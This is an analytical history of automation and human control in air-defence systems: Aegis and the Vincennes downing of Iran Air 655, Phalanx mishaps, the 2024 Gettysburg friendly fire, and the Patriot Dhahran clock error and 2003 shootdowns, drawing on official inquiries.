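The Aegis radar has flat antennas fixed to the sides of the ship and steers its beams electronically, so it can follow many aircraft at once. As in SAGE, a computer turns the echoes into numbered tracks. It adds each aircraft's altitude and any IFF replies, and shares the tracks with other ships by radio data link. The crew work in the combat information center, a darkened room below the bridge. An operator who selects ("hooks") a track sees its details on a small console screen. The captain and senior officers also watch four large screens that show the tracks on a map.

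Crews can automate part of this work with doctrine statements, if-then rules that they write and switch on themselves. A made-up example is "if a track is unidentified, within 20 miles, below 5,000 feet, faster than 400 knots and heading for the ship, treat it as hostile and engage". How far the computer goes when a track meets such a rule depends on the operating mode:

- In manual mode, operators select each target and order each step.
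- In semi-automatic mode, the computer prepares some of the steps and operators order the rest.
- In automatic mode, the computer prepares the whole engagement, but a person must still act before a missile leaves.
- In a special automatic mode, meant for attacks too fast or too large for people to handle, the ship fires at any track that meets the rule unless somebody stops it.

The special mode puts the human on the loop. The captain authorises launches in advance by writing the rule and switching it on, much as Eisenhower authorised a category of nuclear use years before any attack. A key-operated switch can block missile launches in every mode.

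On 3 July 1988 the crew of the Vincennes carried out the firing steps by hand. The air-warfare coordinator gave the order to engage, the missile supervisor asked for confirmation and pressed a "firing authorize" button, and the captain, Will Rogers, turned the key.

### Seven minutes on 3 July 1988

Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking ships in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and the Pentagon then revised its rules of engagement to make clear that captains did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both military and civilian aircraft, and intelligence officers had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday.

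Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, compared the crew's testimony with the data tapes from the Vincennes in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). At about 9:45 a.m. Iranian time, gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter. The Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery closed in, and at 10:13 they opened fire on the boats. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule. The table gives the ranges (in nautical miles) and altitudes recorded on the tapes.

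| Time | Recorded range and altitude | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, just after take-off | The radar detects the aircraft and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 ft | The identification supervisor looks for it in the airline timetable |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 ft | The ship sends its first warning, on the military distress frequency |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft | The supervisor reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14; the ship sends its first warning on the civil distress frequency; one of its two main guns jams |
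| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft | Rogers tells his headquarters that he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 ft | Rogers holds fire and has a fire-control radar pointed at the aircraft |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft | The frigate Sides sends a last warning; operators on the Vincennes report a descent; Rogers decides to fire |
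| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 ft | Two missiles leave the ship, and the first hits at a range of 8 miles and an altitude of 13,500 ft |

Rogers learned of a possible threat only about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he was occupied with the gunboats for most of that time. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep its working gun pointed at them, throwing books and loose equipment to the floor.

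The aircraft's crew never answered the warnings. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and with two air traffic controllers to monitor the distress frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. Fogarty recommended reading out the aircraft's IFF code, from which the pilot would have known at once that the warning was for him.

### How an airliner became an F-14

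IFF equipment replies in several modes. Mode II is military, while civil and military aircraft both use Mode III. Flight 655 transmitted Mode III code 6760 from take-off until the missile hit, and the ship's automatic system recorded no other code for it. But the identification supervisor saw Mode II code 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, on a separate control box for interrogating aircraft.

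The box received replies from only one small area at a time. When the supervisor selected the airliner near Bandar Abbas, the box set that area around it, but the area did not move with the airliner. He did not change the setting for almost 90 seconds, and in that time the airliner flew about seven miles from the area. Fogarty concluded that the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The weather that day formed a "duct", a layer of air that carries radio signals much further than usual.

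The supervisor announced an F-14, and an operator attached that label to the track on the large screen. From then on, the label looked as certain to senior officers as the radar data beside it, although it was based on a single reading.

The Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474, but the number changed to 4131 when the data link matched the track with one from the Sides. By 10:22, 4474 belonged to another aircraft 110 miles away. Some later writers think that Rogers or his officers asked about 4474 and were told about this other aircraft, which was descending.

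The tapes neither prove nor exclude this. They show one fire-control operator selecting the aircraft newly assigned track number 4474 for five seconds, when it was at 11,900 feet and flying at 448 knots. After the shooting, the Vincennes reported its target's speed as 445 knots, much closer to 448 than to the airliner's speed of about 380 knots. The match may be a coincidence, and Fogarty found no case of two aircraft sharing the airliner's track number. But the tapes did not record what Rogers and his two senior officers selected on their own consoles, so nobody can check which tracks they looked up.

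### Stress, displays or command

Fogarty brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist because the crew's memories differed so much from the tapes. The two specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are already sure what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the senior officers, was convinced that an F-14 was attacking. He called out that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting.

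The crew of the Vincennes had reasons to expect a military aircraft. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. The crew of the frigate Sides, who were 18 miles away and not in the gunfight, provide a rough comparison. Some of them thought the same radar track was an airliner, and their captain judged that the aircraft was no threat to his own ship, which it was not approaching head-on.

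Stress may not explain every report of a descent. Fogarty also suggested that the coordinator read out only the range and others took it for altitude, or that he mixed up the two numbers. The figures fit both explanations well. As the aircraft's range fell from 15 miles to 10, its altitude was between 10,000 and 15,000 feet, so anyone who mistook miles for thousands of feet would have thought it was losing 1,000 feet per mile. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the report, gives exactly that rate for the false descent, whereas the tapes show a climb of about 290 feet per mile.

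Such a mix-up cannot explain everything, because two operators remembered a descent beginning at 20 miles or more. But their memories may also be unreliable. Several of the ship's crew recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which the aircraft did not reach until 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea.

The displays made these errors harder to catch. The large screens could not show altitude in real time. The small screens showed only the current altitude, so an officer had to compare two readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted vital data on the large screen, including whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending". Fogarty recommended an altitude display and an IFF box whose listening area followed the selected track.

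Commander Scott Lustig, the air-warfare officer beside Rogers, had the correct altitude on his console but passed on the reports of a descent without checking them. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told investigators. He trusted his colleagues over the machine, so his error was not automation bias. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

Command decisions had also weakened the checks. Before reaching the Gulf, Rogers had moved his most experienced air-warfare officer from the coordinator's post to a seat beside his own. An officer who had not completed his qualification replaced him, and the petty officers lost an experienced supervisor. Lustig also had to report by radio to headquarters. Crist thought the change had removed a double check, though he did not think Rogers could have foreseen this.

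A broader criticism concerns the gunfight itself. David Carlson, captain of the Sides, wrote in 1989 that the Vincennes had not shown much restraint in the weeks before the shooting. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged that the ship had been in Iranian waters, although its warnings to the airliner had claimed otherwise. Without the gunfight, Rogers could have given the aircraft more attention and would have had less reason to think it was coming to help the boats. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a 1992 thesis that The Black Vault has published, also emphasises organisation and context rather than stress.

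The reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crowe argued that without them Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that had left a military airfield, was heading for his ship and did not answer. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". The timeline supports Crist's view. Rogers had said he would fire at 20 miles. When the aircraft reached that range, he already believed it was an F-14, but he held back because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. Over the next ten miles, the two main changes were that the aircraft came closer and that it was reported to be descending.

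How long Rogers could have waited depended on which weapon he feared. Iran's Maverick missiles could reach 13 miles, so an aircraft carrying them was already close enough to attack. An F-14 with unguided bombs would have had to come within two miles. At 385 knots, it would have taken 75 seconds to fly the eight miles to that point. Allowing several seconds for his own missile to fly, Rogers would have had about another minute to check the aircraft's altitude.

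Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander in Bahrain, agreed to the engagement on condition that the ship first warn the aircraft. He had no usable live data from the Vincennes, so he could not check what Lustig told him by radio. In the false nuclear warnings of 1979 and 1980, by contrast, officers at other command posts could look at separate sensor data.

It is uncertain whether an automatic mode would have spared the airliner. Under the example rule given earlier, Aegis would not have fired, because Flight 655 was too high and too slow. Under a looser rule covering any unidentified aircraft that approached within 20 miles and ignored warnings, it would have fired about a minute and a half earlier than Rogers did. Aegis had accurate data on the aircraft's movements, but Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised it as able to identify an aircraft's type.

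On the day of the shooting, President Reagan called it "a proper defensive action" (Reagan Library, 1988). The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first account with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor because his information came from the crew, not the tapes. Fogarty recommended no discipline, but Crist issued a letter of censure to one officer. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identifies the officer as Lustig. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered Crist to withdraw the letter.

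### The Navy's research on decisions under stress

Fogarty and Crist both called for research on how stress affects crews on such ships. In 1990 the Navy began the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme. Its researchers interviewed officers about real incidents and put teams through simulated air-defence problems with ambiguous aircraft and heavy workloads.

The interviews suggested that experienced officers seldom list and compare options. They usually recognise a situation as a familiar type and take the action that goes with it. This is fast and generally works, but it depends on recognising the situation correctly. When the facts do not fit, officers tend to build a story that explains them. Rogers's officers had a story that accounted for almost everything they heard, including the aircraft's silence.

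Researchers at the Navy's laboratory in San Diego designed displays to counter this tendency. One plotted an aircraft's altitude against its range over time, so that a climb appeared as a rising line. Another listed the evidence for and against the aircraft being a threat. In simulator tests, commanders with these displays took more of the appropriate defensive actions in time and asked their crews fewer questions about basic data.

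Other researchers worked on training. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty taught teams to recognise signs of overload and to share useful information before anyone asked for it. Leaders also gave short, regular summaries of the situation, so the others could notice if the leader had misunderstood something. The trained teams did better than they had before the course and better than teams that had not taken it. In another method, crews reviewed their own mistakes after each exercise with an instructor's guidance, which also improved teamwork.

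The experiments support the view that display design and team habits contributed to the error, since changing either one improved performance. They are weaker evidence of how large the improvement would be in combat, because few teams took part and no simulator can make officers believe that they have only a minute to save their ship.

### Phalanx, a gun that fires by itself

The Vincennes also carried two Phalanx guns. One was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode with a "hold fire" command on, so it could search for targets but not shoot.

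Phalanx is a rapid-firing 20 mm gun for destroying missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. Its radar searches for fast objects heading towards the ship, tracks both the target and the gun's own shells, and corrects the aim to close the gap between them. In automatic mode it does all this, including firing, without an operator's approval. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last 1.5 km in five seconds, so a person can do little more than switch the gun on beforehand and stop it if something goes wrong. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempts such defences from some of its reviews.

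Phalanx identifies targets by their movement and has no identification friend or foe (IFF) system. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired a missile at the battleship USS Missouri, which released chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse a missile's radar. The Phalanx on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Some of its shells hit the Missouri. The gun could not detect that a friendly ship lay beyond its target, and its crew had no time to intervene.

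During an exercise in the Pacific in June 1996, an American A-6 aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri when the ship's Phalanx gun shot down the aircraft. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators concluded that a Japanese officer had given the order to fire too early, while the aircraft was still within the gun's range. The officer had authorised an attack on the towed target, but once the gun was free to fire, it could hit anything in its area that moved like a target.

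Phalanx also worked as intended in January 2024, when the destroyer USS Gravely used it in the Red Sea against a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen. American ships usually shot down such missiles much farther away, using missiles of their own. Phalanx's safety record is hard to compare with that of Aegis missiles, because the gun reaches only a mile or so and therefore endangers far fewer aircraft and ships.

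### The Gettysburg, December 2024

Aegis crews in the Red Sea were regularly facing Houthi attacks when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American F/A-18s early on 22 December 2024. The jets were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman, and the cruiser's crew mistook them for Houthi anti-ship missiles. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the two men in the first jet ejected before the missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The ship also tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire on it.

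The Vincennes had mostly accurate data that its officers did not check, whereas the Gettysburg had poor data. Its IFF had failed on and off during the deployment, sometimes showing old replies or failing to match replies to tracks. Link 16, the data network through which aircraft report their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

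The operators on duty did not know that IFF was not working. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that they also believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* says investigators criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. This is a less obvious form of automation bias, because the crew took the lack of a friendly reply as information about the aircraft when it was caused by a fault in their own equipment.

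A built-in safeguard had the same weakness. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on the case, explains that the missile system automatically challenges a target before launch and will not fire if it receives a valid reply in Mode 5, an encrypted military form of IFF. If it cannot receive or match the reply, it treats a friendly aircraft like one that has not answered.

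After the first launch, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the officer overseeing the battle for the strike group gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The launches were about a minute apart, so an immediate order might have prevented the second. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators thought the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped it.

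Investigators held the Gettysburg's captain mainly responsible. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. In 1988 Fogarty had called Rogers's decision prudent, given what his crew told him. The Gettysburg investigators judged the captain against all the information available to him, a stricter standard that Rogers might well have failed.

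U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser Gettysburg. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, so its crew had little chance to learn how the carrier's aircraft normally returned. Forceful backup means that subordinates speak up, and persist, when they think a superior is wrong. On the Vincennes, an officer had suggested that the aircraft was an airliner, and Rogers had raised a hand in acknowledgement before moving on.

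This official summary leaves out the equipment faults, which the investigation describes at length. Navy officials told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected Aegis ships in general and that the service had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. They also announced 15 training measures but would not disclose who had been punished. The captain, Justin Hodges, left the ship on 30 January 2025, which the Navy described at the time as a scheduled change, according to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025).

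*Algorithms of Armageddon* (Galdorisi and Tangredi, 2021) argues that war often moves too fast for people to decide correctly and that the military needs AI to help them. The argument applies in part to the Vincennes, where a program that compared the spoken reports with the radar data could have flagged within seconds that the reports of a descent were false. It applies less well to the Gettysburg. Investigators found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. Software on the cruiser, however, would have worked from the same faulty IFF and Link 16 data as its crew.

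## Patriot: a software fault in 1991 and friendly fire in 2003

Patriot, in service since January 1984, is the Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where two operators watch the tracks, and about six batteries report to a battalion headquarters. The operators must identify each track, as the Aegis crews in the Gulf did, but usually with less outside information. Patriot failed in opposite ways in 1991, when a battery did not fire at a missile that killed 28 American soldiers, and in 2003, when batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

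### A mode borrowed from Safeguard

An operator must approve each shot in Patriot's semi-automatic mode but not in its automatic mode. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard.

That logic had worked at the edge of space, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. Before Patriot entered service, Hawley took part in Army studies which suggested that its automatic mode was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning that it could not reliably handle cases its designers had not foreseen. The Army at first instructed crews not to use it. The mode stayed in the system because it already existed and might be useful in a major war with the Soviet Union.

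Hawley's main criticism is that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing. It has few "decision leverage points", places where an operator can influence one step of an engagement while the computer handles the rest. An operator who doubts the computer's classification of a track can stop the engagement, but can do little to correct the computer's reasoning earlier.

The Army began using the automatic mode in combat during the Gulf War of 1991, because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to approve every step. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down, and after the war the Army was convinced that the mode worked. Its confidence rested partly on an overstated success rate. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reports that the Army first claimed to have intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds,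 and later reduced the claim to 24. A congressional study found good evidence for at most four interceptions.

### A rounding error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, a Scud hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base was running but never engaged the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an audit for Congress, traces the failure to the way the battery's computer measured time.

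Patriot confirmed a Scud in three steps:

1. The radar searched the sky and detected an object that looked like a Scud.
2. From the object's speed and the time of the last detection, the computer predicted where it would appear next and drew a window, called the range gate, around that position.
3. The system then processed only the echoes inside the window. If it found the object there, it treated it as a Scud and tracked it.

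The computer's clock counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second, which the software converted into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer stored only 24 binary digits and cut off the rest, so each tenth was about 0.000000095 seconds too short. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

- In 100 hours the clock counted 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3.6 million tenths.
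- The accumulated error was 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 = 0.34 seconds.
- A Scud flying at 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, covers about 575 metres in that time.

GAO puts the shift at 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Either distance was far too large for the window to still contain the Scud. After eight hours the window had moved by 55 metres, or 20 percent of its width, so it was about 275 metres across. After some 20 hours it had moved by half its width, and the Scud fell outside it. By 100 hours it was more than two widths from where it should have been.

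The crew had little chance of noticing the fault. The system discarded echoes from outside the window, so a missed Scud would have looked much the same to them as no Scud. The operators' power to veto an engagement did not help, because the computer proposed none. The battery also had no built-in data recorder. American commanders had portable recorders but did not connect them, because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

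Israeli crews did use recorders, and on 11 February the Patriot project office in Alabama received their data, which showed the 20 percent shift. Engineers there corrected the software within five days. But they assumed that nobody else ran a battery for eight hours or more at a time, since the Army had designed Patriot to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place. They did not work out how long a battery could run before it stopped tracking Scuds. On 21 February, around the time the battery at Dhahran began its long run, the office warned crews about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours.

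Rebooting the system reset the clock and took 60 to 90 seconds, so a crew that rebooted every eight hours would have lost less than five minutes of operation a day. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Parnas had argued in 1985 that a war against nuclear missiles would be too short for programmers to fix the software. In the Gulf War, programmers had time to change Patriot's software six times between August and February, but one of those fixes still arrived a day late. The engineers who had the Israeli recordings, rather than the operators watching for Scuds, could have prevented the deaths by telling crews to restart the system.

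### A Tornado classified as a missile

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado and killed its pilot and navigator. The aircraft was the second of a pair returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent at about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

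The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. Patriot classified objects partly by their flight path. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover the many types in use around the world, and a jet descending towards its base met those criteria.

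IFF should have corrected the mistake. The battery interrogated the aircraft in Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, and got no answer. According to the inquiry, the Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, a fault that the cockpit warning did not always show. All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, a simpler form of IFF, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry counted this as a contributing factor, although a complete loss of power would presumably have disabled Mode 1 too.

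The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that it fired automatically. It thought that a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

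According to the British account, the crew launched the missile after the track had met all the criteria for an attack in self-defence. A human was therefore in the loop, but the crew's approval added no independent check on the computer's classification. The inquiry says the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms.

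Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives a much shorter decision time, under ten seconds. The British figure probably deserves more weight, because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from American witnesses. The difference affects how much anyone could expect of the crew. They could have called the neighbouring battery if they had a minute, but ten seconds would have left time for little more than accepting or rejecting what the screen showed.

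The two countries also emphasised different causes. US Central Command blamed the Tornado's IFF and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributing factors, most of which concerned Patriot or airspace planning. A working IFF would have saved the aircraft, but narrower criteria or a different route home might also have saved it.

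### An order to get ready

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. They left batteries in automatic mode for ballistic missiles but told crews to put their launchers on standby. The computer could still choose a target, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On the night of 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were flying past Karbala in central Iraq on their way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of what followed. One Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to its headquarters, which labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front line, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made all three crews "increasingly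 confident" that the threat was real.

The tactical director, the officer running the battle at the headquarters, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted the battery to prepare. He either did not know or forgot that it was in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. The battery launched two missiles. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, saw the launches and tried to evade, but the missiles hit his aircraft in less than ten seconds and killed him.

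The Washington Post says that the headquarters ordered the launch. According to the official wording quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the headquarters ordered the battery "to launch status", and this violated the proper procedures. That wording fits Hawley's version better than the Post's.

Standby was supposed to return the decision to fire to a person. But the equipment could fire in response to an order that the person giving it meant only as an instruction to prepare. The director authorised an engagement without intending to, so nobody actually decided to fire.

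It is less clear why the batteries reported a missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference with the radar created a false track when there was no ballistic missile. The interceptors were PAC-3s, a newer type that uses its own radar to steer into its target. When they reached the missile's expected position, their radars searched for it and found the F/A-18. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, suggested that batteries close together had picked up one another's radar signals. A television report quoted in the AI Incident Database describes Patriot operators in Iraq seeing false missile tracks and wondering whether they were real.

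If interference was the cause at Karbala, the second battery's report gave the headquarters only weak confirmation of the first, because both batteries used the same kind of radar and software and may have been picking up the same interference. The duty officers who dismissed the false warnings of nuclear attack in 1979 and 1980 could compare data from satellites and radars, which were less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

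An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the missiles in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The timing supports Hawley, because anyone who wanted to abort the missiles before they reached White had less than ten seconds to realise that they had launched and that the target was wrong. Central Command eventually decided not to discipline anyone.

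The Air Force then barred Patriot batteries from firing without specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. Getting that permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile allows. No Patriot fired again during the invasion. Hawley points out that this safe outcome was also lucky, because no more Iraqi missiles came.

### The pilot who fired at a Patriot

On 24 March, between the two losses, an American F-16 pilot flying about 30 miles south of Najaf received a warning that a ground radar had locked on to him. He fired a missile that homed in on the signal and damaged the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

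Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* says that the crew had left the system in automatic mode while they took cover, and that the radar had misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. If so, nobody was monitoring a system that could fire by itself. The pilot made much the same error as the Patriot crews. When his warning receiver showed that a missile radar was tracking him, he assumed it was Iraqi. But Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon head of weapons testing, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot had done the right thing, since a pilot being tracked by a radar has little time to find out whose it is.

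Pilots already distrusted Patriot. White had named it as one of his main worries in his last e-mail home, UPI (2003) reported.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the invasion. It called the missile defence a "substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. It also found three shortcomings behind the friendly-fire incidents:

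- Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly. Exercises had shown this before, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it.
- Air defences did not share enough data. Radar aircraft and Aegis ships could have helped Patriot crews recognise friendly aircraft, but the links were inadequate and a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's software, displays and procedures suited a heavy missile attack. The crews faced a few missiles in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

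Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) in 30 days, or more than 4,000 for each of the nine enemy missiles. With so few missiles, even rare errors can cause a large share of the alarms. Suppose that Patriot detects every missile and mistakes one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It then gives nine true alarms and 41,000 ÷ 10,000 = 4.1 false ones. About 31 percent of its alarms are false, even though it classifies 99.99 percent of friendly flights correctly.

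| Sorties misread as missiles | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |

The error rates are assumptions. The calculation also treats each sortie as one chance of error, but several of the 60 or so batteries might have observed the same aircraft. The board thought there could have been millions of such observations, so even an error rate far below one in 10,000 per observation could have produced several false alarms.

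In the same 30 days, American batteries made 11 engagements, two of which hit friendly aircraft. Crews engaged ten tracks as ballistic missiles, and nine of them were ballistic missiles. They engaged only one track as an anti-radiation missile, and it was the Tornado. These numbers are too small to give a reliable error rate, but a crew in 2003 had much better grounds for believing a ballistic missile alarm than an anti-radiation missile alarm.

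By the same calculation, trusting the computer makes sense during a heavy missile attack. If an enemy fired 50 missiles in one day, while coalition aircraft flew their average of about 1,370 sorties, the 1 in 10,000 error rate would produce an average of 0.14 false alarms alongside 50 true ones. Fewer than one alarm in 300 would be false, and stopping to check each one could lose more lives than it saved. Patriot's error rate would be the same as before, but the mix of objects in the sky would have changed, and crews who had learned to trust the system without question had no reason to adjust to the change.

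A second check helps most when false alarms are common. If a working IFF identified 90% of the misread aircraft, the 4.1 false alarms in the example would fall to about 0.4. The board also recommended a safe corridor for returning aircraft, which works even when an aircraft's IFF has failed, if the pilot stays in it and the crews know where it is.

Some commentators feared that the remedy would go too far. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, told SpaceNews that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives and that he did not want the accidents to slow future operations. Coyle replied in effect that operators could have more say without much delay. His view fits the Tornado case, in which the Patriot crew may have had a minute to decide, better than a ballistic missile attack, which leaves only seconds.

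### Hawley's remedies and the Army's changes

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how the Army had reached the point where such accidents could happen. He described the operators' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley traced the accidents to decisions made years earlier. Tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the crews' training and procedures did not reflect this. Developers expected operators to catch the computer's errors, and nobody tested whether they could. After the Gulf War, the Army also cut training time and put less experienced people in the control vans. An Army board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

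Hawley proposed two main changes. First, the Army should redesign the automation and the chain of command so that soldiers really decide whether to fire, with more points at which they can question or redirect the computer. Second, it should train crews on difficult and unfamiliar cases instead of set drills, and keep them in the job long enough to become expert. In his later account, he added that developers should test new designs with skilled operators early, while they can still make changes.

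The two changes depend on each other. An extra approval step does little good if an untrained crew approves everything, and an expert crew can do little if the system lets it choose only "stop" or "continue". Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

The Army accepted part of this. In a statement to MIT Technology Review in 2005, it said it was already making "hardware modifications, software changes, and updates to tactics, techniques, and procedures". Hawley reports that it added oversight to firing decisions, taught crews how to question the computer's classifications and included incidents like those of 2003 in their training. It also tested a new battalion command post, similar in concept to the combat information center on an Aegis ship, because it no longer thought two people in a van should conduct engagements.

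The results were mixed. According to Hawley, simulated friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of new software. Army evaluators found that the new version required more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017, Hawley wrote that courses were not much longer, soldiers still moved on too soon, and similar errors still appeared when tests departed from the script. Hawley had urged these changes for decades, so he was not a neutral judge of them, but the evaluators' finding supports him.

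### Has human control become nominal?

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that human control over individual decisions to fire has become nominal as militaries have automated air defences over several decades. An operator is present and may press the button, but often does not understand how the computer chose the target, lacks a wider view of the situation, or has too little time to question the result. Because militaries have come to treat this as normal, Bode and Watts fear that it will set the standard for newer autonomous weapons.

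Hawley agrees with much of their diagnosis. He says officials have treated the requirement for "positive human control" as satisfied if there is "a warm body" at the console. He also says it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He still supports highly automated defences against mass missile attacks, but he wants the Army to use automation more carefully and to treat the system as fallible.

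The two losses of 2003 support Bode and Watts in different ways. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, and perhaps the time, but lacked the information and training to see why they should. The tactical director at Karbala had even less control, since he did not know that his order would launch a missile. Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, said the Defense Science Board had confirmed that the system performed as designed. If so, the design itself left the operators little control.

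The Air Force restored real human control in a day by withholding permission to fire, and it still held that authority in 2017. As a result, Patriot could no longer respond in time to many ballistic missiles. This counts against the idea that human control must become nominal. Commanders can choose how much control to keep, but keeping more weakens protection against fast missiles.

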